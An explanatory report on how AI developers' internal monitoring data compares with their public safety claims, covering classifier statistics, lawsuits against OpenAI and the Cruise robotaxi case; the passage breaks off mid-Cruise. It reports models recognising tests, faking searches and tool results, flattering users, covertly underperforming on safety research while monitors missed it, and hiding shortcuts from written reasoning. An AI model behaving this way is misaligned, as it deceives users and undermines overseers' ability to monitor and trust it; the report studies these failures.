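# When an AI developer's own monitoring data contradicts its public safety statements

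## What production monitoring shows and how far its figures can be trusted

Companies that develop large AI models keep monitoring them after release, using automated systems to check samples of real conversations and count how often a model invents a fact, helps someone plan a crime or encourages a delusion. They also make public statements about how safe their models are. Outsiders can rarely compare these statements with the monitoring data because only a handful of developers hold data on real use, as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has acknowledged. Where a comparison is possible, the two sometimes conflict, and the significance of the conflict then depends largely on what the internal figure measured and who in the company had seen it.

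In March 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking with a public safety estimate that its own later measurement didn't match. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not break OpenAI's harassment policy, which is equivalent to 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. OpenAI expected the rate in real use to be lower, since the estimate ignored the other safeguards around the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI, graded real conversations from the second and third weeks after release. They found 63.4 violations per 100,000 replies, more than a third above the estimate. This is a mild example of a contradiction between public statements and internal data, because OpenAI published both numbers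 and had warned that the estimate was imperfect.

Production monitoring means recording and analysing how a model behaves in real use, whether by customers or the company's own staff. Engineers call the resulting records telemetry. A public safety statement is anything a developer tells the public, customers, investors or regulators about how safe its model is or how it manages risk. One example is a system card, in which the developer reports its tests and safeguards for a particular model. A classifier is an automated system, often itself a language model, that labels conversations as showing a given behaviour or risk. Prevalence is the share of conversations in which the behaviour occurs, or the share of users whose conversations include it.

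Telemetry can end up in court through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data. The duty to preserve requires a company to stop deleting relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Attorney–client privilege keeps confidential requests for legal advice, and the advice itself, out of evidence.

### How a conversation becomes a number

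Monitoring starts with logging, before anyone has looked at the conversations. The company's servers store what the user wrote and what the model answered, along with any reasoning the model wrote before answering and any tools it used, such as a web search.

The analyses leave out much of the log. Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, the Enterprise version, the coding agent Codex and all traffic from the API, which other companies use to build their own products. For technical reasons, it also excluded every conversation with a file attached. Anthropic similarly excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers from the aggregate data it gave three outside research groups in 2026. So a rate from either company describes only part of consumer use, not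 use by hospitals or law firms that have built the model into their own software.

The next step depends on whether the company wants to measure a behaviour or act against a user. For measurement, OpenAI's software removes account identifiers and other identifying information, then draws a sample in which every eligible message has the same chance of selection. A language model labels the sample because there are too many messages for people to label. *Clio* (Anthropic, 2024) points out that users send millions of messages a day and that some of the content would distress human reviewers. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5 Thinking did the labelling, using a fixed set of instructions for each type of misbehaviour. It processed the whole conversation but labelled only the model's last reply.

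Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a somewhat different system, Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. Claude processes a sample of conversations and answers a fixed list of questions about each, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. The system counts the multiple-choice answers and groups similar free-text answers into clusters, and Claude writes a name and description for each cluster. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Even Anthropic employees using the tool for research see only the descriptions and counts.

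Enforcement requires the user's identity, since the company may want to close the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how an automated flag can lead to a call to the police. Classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching (software that compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) flag an account or conversation. Trained reviewers then look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A small number of cases go to investigators, who rate the risk against structured criteria with help from mental-health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. User reports go through the same process, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

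OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its own staff use, which can access company systems and sometimes the code for the safeguards. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the agent's actions and reasoning within 30 minutes of the end of each session. The monitor assigns a category and a severity, and alerts a team to investigate.

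Managers who decide on releases usually see monitoring data only as a rate, a trend or a short list of serious cases. OpenAI has confirmed that it uses such measurements in its decisions on safeguards and deployment. Summarizing the data this way protects users' privacy, but it also divides knowledge within the company. Reading a disturbing conversation doesn't show a reviewer how common such conversations are, and the analyst who knows the rate may never have read one.

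### Forecasts against measurements

Williams and colleagues compared a company's predictions about its own model with what the company measured after release. In a method they call deployment simulation, they took conversations that people had held with an existing model, cut each one off at a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A classifier labelled the new replies, and the share with a given label became the forecast for that behaviour. After release, the team ran the same classifier on real conversations with the new model.

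The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of its three predecessors, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concerned the model's conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The table shows rates for some of these categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

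| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
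| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Some of these forecasts were very good. The simulation correctly predicted that false reports about tools would triple, which nobody could have guessed from the previous model's rate. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

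The simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did no better overall on the team's preregistered statistical test. Many behaviours barely change from one model to the next, so assuming no change is often a decent guess. Where a rate did change by at least half, the simulation came closer in 8 of 11 cases. Across all the models, it predicted the direction of such changes correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 might be predicted as 15 or 6.67.

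The company produced these figures about itself with its own classifier, but the team took several steps that make them more believable. It registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model's release, and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It later found that it had miscopied one of the GPT-5.2 rates, which made its method look better than it was, and published the correction. It also traced the largest errors to a mismatch between the simulated environment and the live one. The team calculated that, with a faithful copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

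For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it did from one model to the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may account for part of that variation, and so may changes in what people ask. A prevalence figure therefore applies to a particular period. Anyone who wants to hold a company to a published rate should note that a figure that was right in a March system card can be wrong by May, even if the company has released nothing new.

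### Why tests before release can mislead

Most of the safety results in a system card come from tests on prompts that the developer chose because they are difficult. OpenAI warns in its cards that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic. Measurements by Williams and colleagues suggest that a better score on hard prompts doesn't reliably mean a better model in use either. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of hard prompts that drew disallowed sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but the rate in real use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. The simulation also got this change wrong. On extremist content, every model in the series had zero failures on the hard prompts, while the rate in real use went from 0.1 to 2.0, down to 0.8 and then up to 4.6 per 100,000. Across 27 such comparisons, the hard prompts pointed in the right direction 16 times, which is not much better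 than chance.

Tests can miss problems because they only catch what somebody thought to test for, and because models can tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from an evaluation or from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, against 5.38% of real conversations. Recognising a test when asked does not show that the model acts on it, but its written reasoning also differed between tests and real use. In tests designed to catch misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the developer learns little from the test about how it will behave with customers.

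A more basic argument would also hold even if the tests were perfect. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the software around it (instructions, memory, tools, interface) and C the setting in which people use it. The paper gives the example of two hypothetical hospitals using the same model. One sends a doctor's question about a drug interaction directly to the model. The other adds software that makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies first. The two systems answer differently even though the model's weights are identical, so nobody can determine which system is safe by testing the model alone. The argument doesn't show how large the difference is in practice. It does mean that a system card and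 a company's telemetry can report different rates and both be accurate, because they measured different things.

### When most of the alarms are false

When a behaviour is rare, a classifier's false flags can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that the model did something dangerous in 200 of 1 million conversations, and that the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It then flags 180 real cases and about 1,000 conversations in which nothing dangerous happened, so only about 15% of its roughly 1,180 flags are correct.

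Someone who took the raw count for the prevalence would report 118 cases per 100,000 when the truth is 20. One can correct for this, if one knows how often the classifier errs:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, the formula gives back the 200 cases, but small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate change the result substantially. If the true rate is 0.1% but the company believes it is 0.08%, the same 1,180 flags give an estimate of about 420 dangerous conversations. If it believes the rate is 0.11%, the estimate is about 90. The estimates differ more than fourfold because of a 0.03 percentage point difference in the assumed rate, which the company could not detect without a very large hand-checked sample.

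A footnote to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the company's classifiers to a medical test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even when it is highly accurate. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 150,000 people for every 100 million, have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It cautioned that small differences in measurement could change such figures considerably.

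Human review removes many of the false alarms, but it doesn't find the 20 real cases that the classifier missed, which are among the 998,820 unflagged conversations. A reviewer who checked 10,000 of those at random would most likely find none. Companies can therefore usually say how many of their flags were right, but they have much more trouble estimating what share of the real cases they caught.

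### What a count of zero allows

If a company examines 100,000 conversations and finds no case of some behaviour, the behaviour could still occur in about 0.003% of conversations, or 3 in 100,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which that chance drops to 5%, which is close to 3 ÷ n. Any lower rate could easily have produced the same result. On a service with 100 million conversations, a rate of 0.003% means 3,000 cases.

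That calculation assumes a classifier that never misses. With one that catches half of the real cases, the limit doubles to 0.006%.

The limit is worse for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet, since there is no classifier for it. Williams and colleagues searched their 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new types and found none. They assumed that they would notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new types at once. On those assumptions, they could exclude anything more frequent than about 0.00286%, which is nearly the same limit as in the example above, despite a sample seven times as large. The frequency of a known behaviour is easier to estimate, but OpenAI still put the floor of its simulation at about 1 in 200,000 messages. For a sufficiently terrible failure, once in 10 million conversations is too often, yet a sample of a million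 would have only about a one in ten chance of including it.

A developer that checks only a sample of its model's outputs can truthfully say "We observed no instances" of a behaviour that occurs every day. A sample with no instances can't support the much stronger claim "The model does not do this."

Sometimes monitoring shows nothing because it can't detect the failure at any sample size. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) is named for this condition, in which a system is failing while every measurement looks normal. Bajaj, an independent researcher, reviewed 36 documented public failures of AI and other automated systems and found that 53% had been silent in this way. The collection is small and wasn't randomly sampled, so the percentage shouldn't carry much weight. Bajaj also makes a more useful distinction, which matters legally, between failures that no available signal could have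 exposed and failures that a known kind of monitor would have caught if anyone had installed it.

### When a flag becomes knowledge

The law treats a company as knowing not only what it can be proved to have known (actual knowledge) but also what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed (constructive knowledge). The question of constructive knowledge arises when a company didn't install a monitor that it easily could have, or when nobody there opened the queue of flags.

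When the classifier produces the 1,180 flags, nobody at the company knows of any specific dangerous conversation. About one flag in seven is real, but no one can yet tell which. An injured user's lawyer would have a hard time proving from the flag alone that the company actually knew of that user's case, but could argue that the company should reasonably have looked at the list. If an analyst then reads 200 randomly chosen flags and finds 30 real cases, the company has good grounds to believe that there are about 180 in all. It can no longer dismiss the whole list as noise, even though it still can't identify most of the real cases.

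A flag may not show harm even if a reviewer has confirmed it. A classifier detects matches with a written policy, and it can misapply that policy. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. On an internal chart, the model would appear to have become more hateful. OpenAI investigated and found that the drop came from requests to translate text containing hateful content, which its policies allow.

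Cluster labels can also overstate the evidence. Anthropic warned its research partners that cluster descriptions in Anthropic Insights tend to give the worst interpretation, partly because Claude is instructed to favour clear descriptions of harm. Claude may label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Labels like these could mislead a jury. Claude will also find a problem in every conversation if the question requires it to name one. Anthropic concluded that such clusters cannot support strong claims about how common a harm is, and recommended using classifiers with fixed categories instead.

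Experts don't fully agree on the underlying cases either. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were acceptable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Logs also cover only the conversation itself, so the company usually has to learn from other sources whether the user came to any harm afterwards.

Flags still have some value as evidence. A flag is a reason to investigate, and how a company responded to it may be more informative to a court than the flag itself.

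### Four kinds of contradiction

An internal record can contradict a public safety statement in four ways, and they call for quite different proof.

A behaviour may be commoner than the company stated. All the statistical difficulties bear on this kind, and anyone who alleges it has to check that the two figures cover the same traffic, the same period and the same unit. The unit alone can produce a false contradiction. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both come from the same analysis, and an executive who quoted the lower one in public while the higher one stood in an internal report would have contradicted nothing. (Whether the choice was candid is another matter.)

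A safeguard may work less well than the company stated. The relevant measure is how often it fails under the conditions the statement covers, which an average can hide. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI has admitted that its safety features are more reliable in short conversations than in long ones. Telemetry showing this difference by conversation length would conflict with an unqualified assurance that the safeguards work, but not with a statement that includes the admission.

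One kind of contradiction is that the company may not have followed a procedure it described. Showing this takes hardly any statistics, because one case file can be enough, but it depends heavily on the exact wording of the promise. On 28 April 2026, OpenAI wrote that when its systems flag an account or conversation, trained personnel assess it in context. Its content-moderation page, last updated on 4 May, says only that its team "may review flagged content". A flag that no human ever opened would contradict the April statement but not the May one.

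Finally, the company may have left out a risk that it knew about. Prevalence matters less here than who had the finding and whether they received it before the statement went out. Calculator hacking, for example, appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI was not tracking the behaviour at the time, but Williams and colleagues concluded that an automated audit of a simulated deployment would have caught it before release. OpenAI described it in later research and reported on it in the GPT-5.4 system card. Silence about it at the launch of GPT-5.1 would therefore raise a question of constructive knowledge, namely whether the company should have looked. If an engineer had reported the behaviour internally before the launch, the question would be one of actual knowledge.

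## Cases in which company records and public statements diverged

Most of what outsiders know about such conflicts comes from lawsuits against OpenAI, and none of the suits described below has reached trial. The complaints give only the plaintiffs' side. Plaintiffs make some of the most serious claims about OpenAI's internal data "on information and belief", meaning they believe the claims but can't yet prove them. Other evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have published several findings that reflect badly on their own models and tests. The only completed case here, which included an admitted falsehood and penalties, involved robotaxis.

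### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 of Adam's messages, with flags rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The lawyers also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They allege that no safeguard ended a conversation, alerted his parents or directed him to a human.

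Of the 377 flags, only 23 scored above 90% confidence, and 196 scored 50% or less. The complaint doesn't give the date of the scoring, which affects what the flags show about OpenAI's knowledge. Adam's parents found the conversations on his devices after his death, and OpenAI offers its moderation classifier to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run the messages through it themselves. In that case, the flags would show what OpenAI's software could detect, which bears on constructive knowledge. If OpenAI's servers recorded the flags while Adam was alive, the family has a better argument for actual knowledge, although the allegations about the flags don't identify an employee who read one.

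OpenAI's classifier scored the last photograph Adam uploaded at 0% for self-harm, a few hours before his mother found his body. The family's lawyers contrast this with the accuracy of up to 99.8% on self-harm given in OpenAI's documentation. That is a fair criticism of the safeguard, but a score of zero couldn't have alerted anyone at the company, so the family's argument that OpenAI knew Adam was at risk has to rest on the earlier messages.

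The lawyers contrast these records with OpenAI's presentation of GPT-4o as a product with built-in safeguards, and in particular with its test scores. According to the GPT-5 system card, published on 7 August 2025, GPT-4o had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but scored 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The lawyers argue that OpenAI "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores" by relying on single questions to test a product it had designed for long conversations. But OpenAI had published both scores before the family sued, so the dispute is about what it said and knew between GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and August 2025.

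OpenAI admitted the problem with long conversations in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day of the lawsuit. It wrote that it had "learned over time" about the problem. The family's lawyers don't know when, but suggest that the company found out either in testing before launch or in the months afterwards. If OpenAI knew by early 2025, it was silent about a known weakness while Adam was using the product, but if it only found out in the summer, its silence is much harder to call concealment.

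The lawyers' broadest allegation is that after OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm conversations in May 2024, its internal reports and testing data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises among users. This would be the most direct conflict between monitoring data and public statements in any of these suits, but the lawyers allege it on information and belief and cite no figure or document to support it.

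OpenAI responded in a court filing on 25 November 2025 that a full reading of the chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for several years before he used it. OpenAI's count doesn't conflict with the family's. Each referral implies that the software had picked up some sign of risk, so the count supports the family's argument about what the system had detected as well as OpenAI's argument about the cause of death.

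The case is now part of a group of coordinated ChatGPT suits. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) addresses a petition to coordinate it with Brooks, Lacey, Enneking, Irwin and others. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the coordinated cases for the plaintiffs in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The court has made no finding on the 377 flags.

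### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to one of the legal complaints, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but didn't tell the police. She opened a second account, which the company says it learned of only after the shooting. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police when OpenAI first flagged the account.

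The two sides agree on a good deal, including the most important fact in the internal record, but they disagree about what happened between the flag and the decision not to call the police. Seven families sued in April 2026, and 30 people who were at the school sued on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators read the flagged conversations, concluded that they posed a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's federal force. The September complaints add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. The plaintiffs allege on information and belief that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it.

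Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public-relations concerns play no part. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon responds to the claims about who decided and why, but doesn't address whether any investigator recommended calling the police, which may be the more damaging claim.

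The public statement closest to these facts is OpenAI's assurance, described earlier, that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks to others. OpenAI made it in April 2026, ten months after closing the account, and also said that month that it had strengthened its safeguards since then. The 2025 decision therefore can't by itself make the 2026 statement false. To show a contradiction, the plaintiffs would need an earlier promise, or evidence that OpenAI was still handling such cases the old way.

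Even an earlier promise in the same words might not be enough to show a contradiction, because it would cover only risks that were both credible and imminent. The plaintiffs say investigators concluded that the risk was credible, but that doesn't show whether anyone in June 2025 thought an attack was imminent. The attack came eight months later.

The plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI should have been alert to the danger by then. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), the suit over Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old catastrophically injured in the shooting, alleges that OpenAI's leaders had "full knowledge" that people had already used ChatGPT to plan violence. OpenAI has acknowledged that it identified an account associated with the Florida State University gunman soon after that attack in April 2025, and it says it passed information to the police.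 This is decent evidence that the company knew of the general danger two months before it flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, but it is little evidence of what the company knew about this particular user.

The September suits brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation and said the province intends to join the litigation. OpenAI then filed dozens of motions to dismiss, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. In November it was still asking the judge to throw out the suits and keep the chat records sealed. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge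 shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company argues conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games. OpenAI has since lost its bid to keep the records secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The logs should show how explicit the flagged conversations were, but not who at OpenAI decided what to do about them.

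### The stalking suit

Jane Doe, the plaintiff in the third case, has OpenAI's own correspondence, which the other plaintiffs mostly lack. Her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, had come to believe during long use of GPT-4o that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea. He also used ChatGPT to produce pseudo-clinical reports about Doe, which he sent to her family and colleagues. He blind-copied her on his emails with OpenAI, and her lawyers, Edelson PC, quote them in their *Complaint* (2026), filed on 9 April.

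On 28 August 2025, OpenAI told the man that it was closing his account for activity in the category "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and later that day the company replied that it had carefully reviewed the account and was upholding its decision. On 29 August it restored the account, saying it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access. On 13 November Doe reported to OpenAI that he was using ChatGPT to stalk her. The company replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

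The emails are good evidence that OpenAI flagged the man, denied his appeal and then reversed itself. They don't show who reversed the decision or what that person had read. Doe's lawyers allege that a human reviewer restored the account even though it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Their evidence for the title is a screenshot that the man sent Doe on about 25 September, nearly four weeks after the reversal. Elsewhere in the complaint, they treat the screenshot as a sign of how he behaved after his account was restored. The conversation may already have existed in August, but Doe can't check because, as her lawyers acknowledge in a footnote, she doesn't have his chat logs.

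In another footnote, the lawyers allege that OpenAI has never publicly disclosed a "Mass Casualty Weapons" classifier and that it appears in none of the company's system cards, policies or safety documents. They take its existence as a strong sign that such content is widespread on ChatGPT. That doesn't follow, since a company has good reason to build a detector for something extremely rare if a single case could kill thousands of people. Leaving one internal category out of a system card also doesn't contradict a public statement, unless OpenAI had claimed to list every category or had denied the risk.

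Doe has a better argument about procedure. OpenAI's published policies prohibited harassment and the profiling of individuals, and an employee told her that the company was reviewing her report. If discovery shows that nobody opened the man's account after 13 November, the company wasn't doing the review it had told her about. At present, she can testify that nobody wrote back and that he kept his access, but she can't testify to what happened inside the company.

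On 13 April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep its suspension of the account in place until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A temporary order like this protects the plaintiff while the case continues and doesn't decide whether her allegations are true.

### The states' suits

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, in a case that concerns marketing much more than any single user. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT is safe, including by describing safety as "core to our mission", and deceptively told parents that it was safe for teenagers. It also alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed to test its models adequately and exaggerated how reliably ChatGPT handles complex tasks, including health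 questions.

Florida's allegations about what OpenAI knew draw almost entirely on material that was already public, not on the company's telemetry. This material includes interviews with Altman, press reports and complaints by former employees that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week. An employee said of that launch, "We basically failed at the process." Florida also quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. The warning shows that OpenAI knew of the risk, but also that it had disclosed it, at least to readers of the report. Florida responds that the advertisements contained no such warning. Whether the disclosure in the report can make up for the omission in the advertisements depends on the legal tests for deception.

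The complaint's figures on real use come from outside OpenAI. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs of one man who had spent weeks convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with the man in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. OpenAI could use its own data to determine how typical those logs were, and Florida may ask for that data in discovery.

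Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The states say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The company also denies wrongdoing in a separate criminal investigation by Florida, according to Mother Jones.

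The public statements in these suits are easy to document because OpenAI made them in advertisements and on its website, but many are too vague for a measurement to contradict. For example, no prevalence figure could refute the claim that safety is core to a company's mission. A claim that a product is safe for teenagers is more specific, and data on how the product behaves with teenagers could seriously undermine it.

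### What the companies disclosed themselves

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first large set of figures on users in distress. They put the share of weekly users with indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%, and the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

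These numbers describe the problems people bring to ChatGPT, not its effect on them. In a September interview that the Raine family's lawyers quote, Altman had given a much smaller figure, estimating that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died by suicide. He based this on worldwide suicide statistics and the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT. His figure counts deaths, whereas the October figure counts living users whose messages showed warning signs, so both could be right.

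On 14 October, 13 days before the estimates came out, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. The number of people in crisis, estimated at 1.2 million, might have been exactly the same even if every ChatGPT reply in those conversations had been perfect, so it doesn't refute his claim. Testing the claim would require comparing, before and after the changes, the share of replies to people in distress that were harmful.

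OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users found the model absurdly flattering. The company explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery among those it used to decide on the launch. It released the update because of the positive evaluation and trial results, a decision it later called wrong.

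OpenAI had an internal record indicating a problem with the update, but it consisted of a few people's impressions, and the company gave more weight to the measurements. It would be an overstatement to say that the company knew the update was unsafe. Florida and Doe both cite the episode in their complaints as evidence that OpenAI understood the dangers of a flattering model. That argument has merit for events after April 2025, since OpenAI described the problem in public, but the episode is much weaker evidence of what the company knew when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024.

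In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done poor work on purpose, or something close to it. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during some safety research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as research on making models more capable, and about 10% when they presented it as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The company says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

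OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which staff noticed by looking at the work. This result matters more for the company's public statements. OpenAI had previously described its monitoring of the coding agents its employees use, and readers could reasonably have expected it to catch an agent that was quietly failing at its job. The company hadn't promised that it would, so the result shows a limit of the safeguard rather than a broken promise. If OpenAI had kept the experiment private and continued to cite the monitors as reassurance, the case would look more like a contradiction between its records and its statements. In 2026 OpenAI also paused an internal model after monitoring found behaviour that its tests had missed.

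Google reported a related problem in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, because training had partly taught it to leave them out of its reasoning. Google presented this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If it had published only the 61% fall, as evidence that the model had become more honest, it could have misled the public with an accurate figure.

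The companies deserve some credit for these disclosures, since no lawsuit forced them to release the figures. But they chose which findings to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar ones they withheld.

### Cruise, a completed case

Among proven cases, the best comparison is Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it tried to pull over. Its cameras and sensors recorded the whole incident.

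Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. Its first report, on 3 October, left out the dragging, and so did a follow-up ten days after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before a meeting with California regulators on 3 October. At that meeting, Cruise's staff relied on a video to show the regulators what had happened, but the internet connection was poor and nobody explained what the video was supposed to show.

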